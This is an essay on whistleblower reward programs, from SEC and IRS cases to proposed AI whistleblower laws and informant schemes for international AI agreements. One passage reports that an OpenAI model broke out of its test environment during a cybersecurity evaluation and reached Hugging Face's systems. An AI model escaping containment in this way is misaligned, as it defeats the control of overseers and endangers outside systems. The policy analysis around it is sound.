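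In deciding whether to reduce an award for delay, the SEC considers whether the whistleblower knew the facts but failed to take reasonable steps to report or stop the violation, whether they came forward only after learning of an investigation, and whether they had a good reason to wait. In 2015 it paid more than $325,000 to a former employee of an investment firm and said the award would have been higher if the person had not waited until after leaving the firm to report. The SEC regularly reduces awards for delay. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight, between a sixth and a quarter of all the awards it made that year.

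These cuts show that people delay, but not that they delay to increase the award. Insiders also wait because they are afraid, still gathering proof or giving the company a chance to act. Nobody has measured how many wait for the money. The penalty reduces what someone who has kept quiet for two years out of fear can expect for speaking up. The 10% minimum limits this problem but also weakens the penalty. The first-to-file rule in qui tam cases works better against delay when several people know about the fraud, because each could lose the whole award to a colleague who files first.

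### Paying people who took part

Bradley Birkenfeld, an American banker who helped rich Americans hide money at the Swiss bank UBS, received both a prison sentence and one of the largest whistleblower rewards in history. In 2007 he took evidence about the bank's methods to the US authorities, but prosecutors said he concealed his dealings with his largest client, a property developer. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison.

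UBS paid $780 million in 2009 to settle the criminal case against it, and Switzerland later agreed to hand over details of about 4,450 accounts. Birkenfeld left prison in August 2012 after about two and a half years. The next month the IRS awarded him $104 million.

The IRS could pay Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker, because tax law excludes only people convicted for planning and initiating the evasion. Under the False Claims Act or the SEC program, a conviction for his part in the scheme would have ruled out any payment. Critics of the tax rule object that he profited from a crime he had helped to commit. Supporters can point to the money his evidence helped to recover. By 2018, according to the IRS, more than 56,000 taxpayers had used its programs for declaring hidden offshore accounts and had paid $11.1 billion, over 100 times his award. Some of the credit belongs to a 2010 law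 that made foreign banks report their American customers.

Birkenfeld's treatment may have discouraged as many insiders as it encouraged. Between 2010 and 2012, other Swiss bankers who were thinking of reporting could see that a whistleblower was in prison and had received no reward. An award does not protect an accomplice from prosecution, so an accomplice with a lot to confess also needs a deal with prosecutors. Birkenfeld might have avoided prison if he had told prosecutors everything at the start.

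British regulators have raised the possibility that a trader could draw others into an insider-dealing conspiracy in order to report them for a reward. When the SEC calculates an award, its rules exclude any sanctions that a company pays mainly because of conduct the whistleblower directed, planned or initiated. A ringleader who hides that role might still get paid, but would depend on the people they reported not to reveal it.

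The regulators' other worry was that defense lawyers would attack the credibility of a witness who stood to gain from a conviction. This is a real problem, but prosecutors already face it when they call accomplices who testify in return for a shorter sentence. A jury can learn about a reward just as it learns about a plea deal.

### The lawyers' share

Platt's summary of his research covers every successful SEC and CFTC whistleblower through 2020 and describes a program in which lawyers matter a great deal.

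| | SEC | CFTC |
|---|---|---|
| Awards to people with lawyers, compared with people without | 2 times as many | 2 times as many |
| Total money to people with lawyers, compared with people without | 5 times as much | 28 times as much |
| Share of money won by one firm's clients | One-fifth | Two-thirds |

Lawyers choose their clients, so these figures don't show how much a lawyer improves a weak tip. But they fit Platt's main argument that the agencies have in effect handed the screening of tips to a few private firms that aren't accountable to anyone for the cases they turn away.

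Whistleblower lawyers typically take 30% to 40% of an award, plus expenses. If the engineer paid 40% of her $6 million, she would need a 28% chance of success to break even by reporting, up from 17%. Hiring the lawyer would therefore make financial sense only if it raised her chance of an award by at least two-thirds. But the SEC accepts anonymous tips only through a lawyer, so she may have no choice.

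Platt estimated in 2022 that lawyers and other intermediaries had taken up to $300 million, nearly a third of the award money. In *Going Dark(er)* he put their share at up to 25%. He argues that the $300 million could have roughly quadrupled the SEC's screening staff. But Congress would have had to appropriate it for that purpose, and lawyers' fees also pay for work that the staff would otherwise do.

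He also found that about a quarter of the SEC's award money went to clients of former SEC lawyers. Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy outlet, obtained the same documents and replied that 64 firms had won awards and more than 80% of them had never employed a former SEC lawyer. It added that 54 winners had no lawyer. The reply quotes Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer with an interest in the program's reputation, but the numbers come from the SEC.

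Both sets of figures can be right, because Platt counted money and his critics counted firms. According to The American Prospect, a single practice led by Jordan Thomas, a former SEC official, won about 20% of the SEC's award money through 2022. If that is the firm that won one-fifth of the money in Platt's data, the other 11 or so firms with former SEC lawyers shared only about 5%, an average of less than half a percent each. The roughly 52 firms without such lawyers averaged about 1% each. On these rounded figures, experience at the SEC did not help most firms, and Thomas's practice was an exception. It may have done well through skill, connections or an early start, but the data don't show which.

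The case of Carson Block, a short seller who publishes research on the companies he bets against, makes connections look more important. In 2022 the SEC awarded him $14 million although its own staff had said he didn't qualify, according to press reports that Platt cites. Platt says Block's lawyer was the former official who had dominated the program for a decade. The SEC can waive its rules, but it refused a waiver to the John Doe who had gone to the press first. The SEC explains so little that outsiders can't tell whether it was fair to treat the two differently.

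Platt's proposed reforms include a cap on lawyers' fees and rules on contacts between officials and whistleblowers' lawyers, according to The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Private Lawyers' Role in Whistleblower Programs*. A cap could lead lawyers to turn down some cases. If a case has a one-in-five chance of winning a $6 million award, a 40% fee is worth $480,000 to the lawyer on average, and a 15% fee $180,000. A lawyer who expected to do $250,000 of work would turn the case down under a 15% cap. Platt also suggests that agencies publish what successful tips have in common, which would help people without lawyers and cost very little.

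### Britain's case against rewards

Two British regulators set out many of these objections in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014). They were the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees the conduct of financial firms, and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. After a parliamentary commission recommended more research on rewards, officials from both visited the American agencies in autumn 2013. The regulators concluded that rewards would be unlikely to increase the number or quality of tips.

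The regulators also had their own reasons for opposing rewards. Fewer than 1% of the tips they received led to fines, because most led to closer supervision instead, so paying whistleblowers a share of the fines would have left almost all of them with nothing. Senior staff at financial firms already had a duty to report wrongdoing, and the regulators didn't want to pay them for doing it. They also feared that the public would resent payments of millions to people who were already well paid. The Financial Conduct Authority's whistleblowing cases had risen by 55% in 2012 and 42% in 2013 without rewards.

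The regulators' case against rewards was weakest in its evidence about the United States. They relied on American officials who had reported no significant increase in tips, but the SEC had been taking tips under its new rules for only about two years. They also said that no empirical evidence supported rewards, without mentioning Dyck and colleagues, who had already found that employees exposed a much larger share of known fraud in health care, where rewards were available. That study covered American health care, so it did not contradict the regulators' claim, which was limited to financial services, but it did give good reason to doubt it.

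The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, sent the regulators *Creating an Effective Anti-Corruption Program* (2018), a rebuttal to their note, because officials and campaigners were still relying on it. Sam Woods (2018), head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, replied within two weeks, but the two regulators did not start paying whistleblowers.

In *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* (2021), the economists Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo made the academic case for rewards, arguing that many claims in the European debate, some of them from important institutions, had no empirical backing or openly contradicted independent research. Later studies have strengthened their position. Dey and colleagues found more suits after rewards rose, and Berger and Lee found a decline in suspicious accounting. But neither study addresses the British point that most tips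 never lead to a fine. For example, an employee whose warning leads a regulator to make a bank hold more capital gets nothing from a reward set as a percentage of the fine.

British policy has since changed, but mainly outside financial regulation. The competition authority pays up to £250,000 for tips about cartels, and in 2024 the director of the Serious Fraud Office called for paying whistleblowers. HMRC's 2025 scheme was the biggest change, because it offers a share of the tax collected with no fixed ceiling. Its terms avoid some of the regulators' objections, because most weak tips will fall short of the £1.5 million minimum and people with a legal duty to disclose can't claim. A bank employee who reports a rich client's tax evasion to HMRC could receive £225,000 or more, but one who reports the bank to the Financial Conduct Authority for deceiving its investors can't claim a comparable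 reward.

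## Rewards for reporting dangerous AI development

The SEC program and the False Claims Act cover AI companies like any other business, so some employees of these companies can already earn a reward. Suppose the engineer now works for a company that trains large AI models and learns that its newest model failed a safety test that managers claim it passed. Whether she can earn a reward depends mainly on whom the managers told.

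If the company gave investors the false result, it may have committed securities fraud, and the engineer can send the SEC a tip. The company's shares don't have to trade on an exchange. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with deceiving its investors. If the engineer's employer had raised billions using the false result and the SEC collected $500 million, her award would be $50 million to $150 million. But the SEC would have to show that the result mattered to investors, who may care less about a danger to the public than about sales.

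Her protection against retaliation would depend on the company. Sarbanes-Oxley may cover employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points out, but it generally doesn't cover employees of private companies. Dodd-Frank would protect her at either kind of company, provided she reported to the SEC before her employer retaliated.

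The SEC has already brought cases over false claims about AI. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes settlements with two investment advisers that had exaggerated their use of AI, a practice called AI washing. Their penalties totaled $400,000, below the $1 million required for a whistleblower award, so a whistleblower in either case would not have received one.

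An AI company that lies to the government could face a qui tam suit. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI developers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Suppose the engineer's employer won such a contract by claiming that its model had passed the test, and the government paid $50 million for a service worth $30 million. Triple damages on the $20 million overpayment would be $60 million, and her share would be $9 million to $18 million.

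Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in September 2026 that would probably let insiders bring more qui tam suits. Companies with large Pentagon AI contracts would have to report how they vet staff and prevent the theft of their models, and recertify the report at least every 90 days. A company that knowingly certified something false to keep its contract could face such a suit. A government can attach a reward to a safety rule by writing the rule into its contracts, but only for companies that sell to it.

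### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI.

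Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC. National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025) lists four allegations about OpenAI's agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the terms of the agreements secret.
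- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers.

These claims come from one side, and *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblowers, repeats them almost word for word. According to Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, OpenAI apologized soon after the news broke and promised not to enforce the disputed terms. They point out that this promise doesn't bind other AI companies, which could still propose similar contracts.

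The complaint relied on the SEC's rule against impeding tips, so the SEC didn't need to decide whether OpenAI's models were dangerous. The whistleblowers could receive an award, depending on the fine. They would share $1.8 million to $5.4 million if OpenAI paid $18 million, as J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm did, but would get nothing if it paid $130,000, as KBR did.

### When danger breaks no law

The harder problem is conduct that endangers people without deceiving investors or the government. Bullock and Arnold describe an imaginary company whose internal tests show that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to keep up with its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, misstates the test results in public and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold think a prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but that it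 is "highly uncertain" whether the conduct would be illegal before one.

They wrote before September 2025, when California passed SB 53, which regulates developers of the most powerful AI models. The law forbids false statements about catastrophic risks, so the company's misstatement could now be illegal in California, though releasing the dangerous model might still be legal.

In the summer of 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it's unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk in advance and told a government body. No program would have paid a reward for the warning, because it would not have led to a fine.

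Much of the existing law on whistleblowers covers only reports of violations. California's general whistleblower statute protects people who report a breach of some law, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, and the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials also applies only to reports of suspected violations. SB 53 adds protection for reporting a catastrophic risk, which is a risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from certain causes, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Commenting on a draft of the bill, LawAI said it might not protect a researcher who reported that a model helps terrorists make conventional explosives.

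Voluntary rules have the same gap. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers may give the government early access to their most advanced models, but it ruled out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The accord on superintelligence that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September covers internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported, but it is also voluntary. An employee who proved that a company had broken these promises would expose a breach that carries no fine. She might still have an SEC case if the company had told investors it was keeping them.

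A bill introduced in November 2026 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require government reviews of powerful models before release. If a company released a model without one, insiders would have a legal violation to report.

### A share of what fine?

Even when AI safety laws set fines, most are too small to support a percentage reward. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Union's AI Act allows larger fines for developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the three laws gives whistleblowers a share of the fines.

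| Law | Largest fine | 10–30% share |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000–300,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000–900,000 |
| EU AI Act, company with $5 billion in turnover | $150 million | $15–45 million |
| EU AI Act, company with $50 billion in turnover | $1.5 billion | $150–450 million |

A single violation of SB 53 would not earn a whistleblower an award under an SEC-style program. The SEC requires sanctions of more than $1 million, and SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at exactly $1 million. Two maximum fines would qualify if the program added them together, so an award could depend on whether a court counted a misleading safety plan as one violation or several.

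Whether the engineer can expect to gain by reporting depends heavily on the size of the fine. Her expected loss from retaliation is still $1 million. The top share of an SB 53 fine, $300,000, wouldn't cover that loss even if she were certain to be paid. The top share of the EU fine on a company with $5 billion in turnover would cover it if she had just over a 2% chance of being paid. But that calculation assumes the maximum EU fine, 3% of turnover. The European Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026, so it's too early to say how close real fines will come to the maximum.

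Even $45 million may not be enough for the most sought-after researchers. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

### What thirty earlier cases suggest

Beri and Baker's study is the main attempt to base an AI reward program on evidence about real whistleblowers. Its cases date from 1978 to 2020, before today's AI companies became prominent. The researchers drew 30 of the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. They used interviews, news reports and academic articles to record 58 details about the person, organization and report in each case. Fraud was the most common type of wrongdoing (23%), followed by safety violations (20%).

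Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in the study faced retaliation; the figure is a range because the sources lacked information on some cases. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people, or 13%, received death threats. Reporting hurt the careers of 43% to 57% but helped those of at least 17%. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organization, and at least 83% eventually reported outside it.

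Only eight of the 30 (27%) had a financial motive. Five could hope for money from outside their organization, such as a share of a False Claims Act recovery, and five could expect to gain through their organization, as an auditor might by finding fraud. Two had both motives. Money may have been the only motive for one, Harry Markopolos, who tried to expose Madoff.

Beri and Baker argue that the low figure isn't evidence against rewards, since so few of the 30 used a channel that could pay. It doesn't support rewards either, so the recommendation to pay whistleblowers depends mainly on economic models, laboratory experiments and the SEC's record.

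The cases also suggest a problem with percentage rewards that the study doesn't discuss. In 43% of them, the organization accused of wrongdoing was part of a government, and the most common industry was intelligence. Governments seldom fine their own agencies, so a reward set as a percentage of sanctions would often have been zero. An AI whistleblower program would have the same problem if a government developed dangerous systems itself.

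A more basic limit, which Beri and Baker acknowledge, is that the sample includes only well-known whistleblowers who got their information out. It therefore can't show how they differ from those who were ignored or those who stayed silent. The researchers tried to compensate by recording what they could about colleagues who didn't report, but the details were too sparse to publish. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, but the sample may understate how many whistleblowers want it, because those who stay anonymous rarely become famous.

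Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office:

- **Money:** pay a large percentage of the sanction, and set sanctions high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law.
- **Protection:** ban retaliation, and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
- **Anonymity:** accept anonymous tips, and secure the office's computers against attempts to identify the people who sent them.
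- **Staffing:** give the office enough people and money to process tips well.
- **Trust and advice:** publicize the program, show that it works, and help potential whistleblowers judge whether they have seen a violation.

Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a percentage of the sanctions, which makes sense only if the sanctions are high, as they also recommend. No American law on AI safety yet sets such sanctions. Beri and Baker warn against introducing very high sanctions and rewards all at once, because companies could cite a generous program to argue against audits and other rules. They suggest widening the program's scope gradually. Some people, such as auditors, might not qualify for rewards because they already have reason to look for violations.

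Two of their other suggestions matter more for AI than for most industries. The office could help employees decide whether an unreleased model counts as high-risk, which is harder to judge than whether an invoice is false. It could also arrange S visas, which the United States grants to foreign witnesses, for insiders in places such as Taiwan, where much of the chip industry is based.

Beri and Baker know of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than their own. There is therefore little direct evidence for paying AI whistleblowers, and most of what we know about whistleblower rewards comes from fraud cases.

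### Fine-insured bounties

A more radical proposal would combine very large fines with mandatory insurance so that the fines are paid. The economist Robin Hanson described it in a 2018 blog post, *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*. The government sets a fine for each crime and a bounty for whoever proves that someone committed it. Everyone must have an insurer that will pay their fines, and the insurer and client agree on the price and conditions. People who want to stop dangerous AI research have suggested using this scheme against it.

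Suppose a government banned training a certain kind of model, set the fine at $5 billion and offered a bounty of $1.5 billion. An insurer that saw a 1% chance per year of having to pay the fine would charge a developer at least $50 million a year. If the developer let the insurer inspect its computers and this cut the chance to 0.2%, the premium could fall to about $10 million. The developer would save $40 million a year by accepting inspection, and the government wouldn't have to order it. The bounty could also make insiders afraid that others would report them, making it harder to run a secret project that depends on many people staying quiet.

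The main objection is that insurance works badly for deliberate acts. A fire insurer can rely on its clients not wanting a fire, but a developer that expects to earn $50 billion from a banned model would gladly let an insurer pay a $5 billion fine. California law already bars insurers from covering a client's willful wrongdoing. An insurer would need the right to recover the money from the developer, which would make it more like a guarantor.

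Insurers would also have mixed incentives. An insurer wants to prevent a violation, but once one has happened, it stands to lose $5 billion if anyone finds out. It then has as much reason as the developer to pay witnesses to keep quiet.

A $1.5 billion bounty would strongly tempt people to fabricate evidence. An employee could secretly start a forbidden training run and then report it. Computer logs might expose this, but an employee with enough access could alter them. Buccirossi and colleagues argue that large rewards need criminal penalties for lying, and their argument would apply especially to a bounty this large.

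The scheme would apply only to insured developers. A government could require cloud providers and chip sellers to ask for proof of insurance, but a hidden project with its own hardware might avoid the scheme, and so would foreign developers. Insurers also have limited capital, so no fine could match the damage from a catastrophe.

Most important, fine-insured bounties don't address dangerous AI development that is legal. A legislature would still have to define the forbidden act clearly enough for a stranger to prove it in court. A limit on the computing power used to train a model might be clear enough, but a ban on releasing "dangerous" models would not be. A huge fine for breaking a vague rule could also discourage useful research.

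### The bills before Congress

The main bill on AI whistleblowers offers them protection but no money. Senator Charles Grassley, who led the 1986 revival of the False Claims Act, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or a manager with the power to act.

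Besides violations of federal law, the bill covers reports of security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and of any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that such a problem exists. The cybersecurity tester in Bullock and Arnold's example would therefore have a good claim to protection.

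A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could take these rights away. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto say there are no rewards because Congress usually offers them only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it hasn't done for AI.

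The value of double back pay may depend on whether courts count equity as lost pay. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite self-reported figures in which the median engineer at the AI company Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If an engineer on that pay spent two years out of work, double back pay would be about $2.2 million with equity but only $1 million to $1.2 million without it. Ganz and Koch think courts will probably count lost equity, but they want this written into the law.

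Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but list several weaknesses:

- The "failure to appropriately respond" wording gives employers a ready defense. A company could point to almost any safeguard, however weak, and claim that it had responded.
- The bill doesn't cover violations of state law, although states such as California have moved faster than Congress on AI.
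- Independent researchers who test models without a contract as an employee or contractor of the developer may have no protection, and the developer can simply cut off their access.
- Foreign employees could lose their right to stay in the country along with their jobs.
- A company that retaliated would owe compensation but no fine.

They propose fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They also want courts to presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company says its reasons were unrelated to her objections, which she disputes. Under the proposed presumption, the company would have to prove that they were unrelated.

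Ganz and Koch suggest that fines for retaliation should ideally go to the person who suffered it, which could make them a kind of reward. But the payment would depend on retaliation, so someone whose tip prevented a disaster would get nothing if their employer did not retaliate.

The bill bans contracts that waive the rights it grants, which helps people who have already spoken. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such agreements also silence employees who don't know that a court would refuse to enforce them, citing a 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. They would copy the SEC's rule and make it illegal to impose such an agreement at all.

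In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered protections nearly identical to those in his proposal as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment strengthens the proposal by covering contractors, but the original text already covers independent contractors. In late September Grassley also asked the Senate to pass the Act by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. The Act was still pending in November, according to Legal 500.

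In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act in June 2026, a 269-page draft that includes whistleblower protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they later split most of it into 11 bills and introduced the safety rules separately as the FRONTIER Act. That bill would require developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organizations. Insiders would then have more violations to report, and whistleblowers could receive a percentage of the resulting fines.

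The draft would also have overridden many state laws on how companies build models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

Among the proposals for AI, only the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in April 2025 to catch people who smuggle advanced AI chips abroad in breach of American export controls. It would create a program at the Commerce Department that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected. A percentage award suits this offence because export fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. A tip that exposed $100 million of smuggled chips could lead to a $200 million fine and an award of $20 million to $60 million. If the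 smuggler had hidden the money abroad, the government might collect far less, and the award would be smaller.

| Proposal | Protects whistleblowers | Pays them | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | No | Pending |
| Amendment to the defense bill | Yes | No | Congress still negotiating the defense bill |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes | No reward reported | Split up; safety bill under revision |
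| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Yes | 10–30% of fines | Introduced in 2025 |

Chip smuggling became a major issue in the negotiations over the defense bill that autumn. Lau and colleagues name four chip bills whose provisions lawmakers were considering adding to the defense bill, but the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is not among them. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, so Grassley will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee.

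### Fixed payments and standing funds

A government could also pay for warnings that lead to no fine. It could offer a fixed sum when experts confirm that a danger is real, as some software companies do when outsiders report security flaws. The payment could come quickly, perhaps before the company releases the model. The Justice Department's new fraud program works similarly, but its payments are far too small for someone in the engineer's position.

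A whistleblower who expects to lose $1 million by reporting, and sees a one-in-four chance that the government will confirm her warning and pay, would need an award of more than $4 million to come out ahead. A fund of $300 million, the size of the one planned for money-laundering tips, could make 75 payments of $4 million. Congress would have to provide the money or collect it from the industry, because a program that produced no fines couldn't refill its fund. A levy of 0.1% on ten companies with revenue of $5 billion each would raise $50 million a year, enough for 12 payments.

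Fixed payments address the British regulators' objection that most useful tips lead to closer supervision rather than fines, but not their objection that some people already have a duty to report. Many AI safety researchers are employed to find dangers. If the government paid for each danger it confirmed, a tester might hide a finding from her managers and sell it to the government, or make a weak result look alarming. A program could require her to report inside the company first, but managers would then know whom to bribe or punish.

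Deciding what counts as a danger would be just as difficult. In a fraud case, a court or a settlement fixes the amount that the reward is based on. A payment for danger would depend on officials' judgment of what a model might do, and on experts whom the government would have to compete with AI companies to hire. Insiders would expect no reward if officials were strict, and would submit many speculative warnings if officials were generous. Beri and Baker's advice to staff the office well would matter even more here than at the SEC, which struggles to screen tips about familiar kinds of fraud.

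Paying whistleblowers could also threaten the broad support for helping them. Bullock and Arnold note that even some opponents of AI regulation liked SB 53's whistleblower provisions, partly because a ban on retaliation places almost no burden on an honest company. Rewards would bring more tips and investigations, so companies worried about their trade secrets might fight rewards much harder than they fought the ban.

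A smaller public fund could replace the pay and equity that whistleblowers lose, without offering any profit. It would cover anyone who made a reasonable report and suffered for it, whether or not a fine followed. The research on unemployment benefits suggests that people report more when losing a job costs them less. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, Koch's non-profit, already offers defense grants to AI whistleblowers. A public fund would pay about $2 million to someone in Kokotajlo's position. It would do little for an insider who fears losing a career more than a salary, but it would give nobody a reason to invent a danger.

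## Rewards for reporting treaty violations by states

Proposals to pay AI whistleblowers rely on the government wanting their reports, but under an international agreement the violator may be the government itself. In September 1992 the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that his country had developed new nerve agents while negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The security service arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with disclosing state secrets and did not drop the case until 1994.

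Unlike a company, a government can imprison an informant, threaten her relatives and classify her evidence, and its own courts would hear her complaint about retaliation. If its law promised her a reward, it could refuse to pay. The money, the protection and the reporting channel therefore have to come from outside the country.

There is usually no fine to share either, because treaties rarely fine the states that break them. In the engineer's inequality, a fixed payment R takes the place of her share of the sanctions, and reporting pays when

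p × R > q × L

Suppose the engineer now works on a secret AI project that breaks such an agreement. She values the harm that prison or exile would do to her and her family at $20 million, and thinks there is an even chance that her government will catch her. If inspectors would confirm her report one time in four, the reward must exceed $40 million to outweigh the risk. A reporting channel that cut the chance of being caught to 5% would lower that figure to $4 million. Many people would refuse to take a 50% risk of prison or exile for any reward, so a safe channel probably matters more than a large reward.

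### Paying for news of hidden weapons

In the 1950s American officials feared that Soviet agents would smuggle an atomic bomb into the country. The U.S. *Atomic Weapons Rewards Act of 1955* promised up to $500,000 for original information about illegal atomic weapons or special nuclear material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium. A board that included the secretaries of the Treasury and Defense and the director of central intelligence decided whom to pay and how much.

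Congress amended the law in 1974, and the current version is in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*). The attorney general now decides on rewards, but the president must approve any of $50,000 or more. The amendment added illegal exports to the activities covered, and the chapter also allows the usual admission rules for foreigners to be waived. The *Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Rewards Regulations* (1982), in the Code of Federal Regulations, set out how the Justice Department handles claims.

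There is no well-known case of a payment under this law, so it provides little evidence about whether such rewards work. The maximum reward is still $500,000 and would have to be about $6 million to match its 1955 value. The law covers only weapons and material brought into, made in or taken out of the United States, so a Soviet official who revealed a secret bomb factory in the Urals would not have qualified.

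The State Department's Rewards for Justice program pays for information about events abroad. Since 1984 it has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people, mostly for help against terrorists. It paid $30 million to the person who revealed where Saddam Hussein's sons were hiding in 2003. It has also offered up to $10 million for information about people acting on a foreign government's orders to attack American infrastructure or interfere in elections, and up to $5 million for information that disrupts the financing of North Korea's weapons programs.

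Rewards for Justice shows that a government can offer informants relocation and pay them large sums without a fine to fund the payments. But the United States decides which wrongdoing qualifies for a reward, and it has no reason to include its own. The accused government will also see the informant as a foreign agent. An agreement between rivals would need a reporting channel that both sides accept.

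### Citizens as inspectors

Seymour Melman, an engineering professor at Columbia University, argued that a government would need many people to hide a stockpile of weapons, and that a leak from any one of them could ruin the plan. His study, *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), included a part called "Inspection by the People" and suggested that an international agency could reward citizens who reported violations.

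Bansak (2012) describes several proposals from that period for a network of citizen informants under an international inspectorate, some with financial incentives. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) proposed looking for violations "in people, not in places", a method that would suit almost any limit on weapons and would supplement physical inspections. The physicist Leo Szilard imagined the president explaining on television that the government wanted the agreement kept and would not condone secret violations.

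Critics found this utopian, because a citizen who reports a secret weapon to foreigners normally commits a crime. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, tried to solve this problem in the early 1990s with what he called societal verification. He argued that citizens should have a right and a duty to report violations, in a text republished by LASG, a disarmament group in New Mexico. He wanted countries to write this into national law, and thought a specific clause in the treaty would make them more likely to do so.

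A legal right to report violations offers little protection where the courts obey the government, and a duty to report them could lead to punishment for people who stay silent out of fear. A treaty clause creating either one would still give other states grounds to object if a government prosecuted an informant.

The Soviet biological weapons program is a hard test of Melman's argument. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned such weapons and then built a secret network, Biopreparat, with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned its scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. If 20,000 employees each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of reporting in a given year, about two would have come forward annually. Many employees did not know the purpose of their work, and those who did had few safe ways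 to tell anyone.

Pasechnik's defection shows how much one insider can reveal, but it did not end the program immediately. Moscow denied the violation until President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

### Three proposals for AI agreements

Researchers have revived these ideas for agreements that would limit the development of advanced AI. The table compares what three proposals offer informants.

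| Proposal | Money | Safety | Way of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Not specified | Asylum guarantees | Channels that resist state surveillance |
| Baker and colleagues | Possible rewards for confirmed claims | Anonymity, possibly asylum | Routine visits to a building that inspectors secure |
| Scher and colleagues | "Incentives", with no amount | Ban on retaliation, asylum, safe travel | Confidential channels, anonymous if wanted |

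Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate the feasibility of whistleblower programs "High" and estimate that they would take less than a year to develop. Most of the other methods they examine need years of research. They assume that governments are heavily involved in the leading AI projects and that the violators are states with ample resources.

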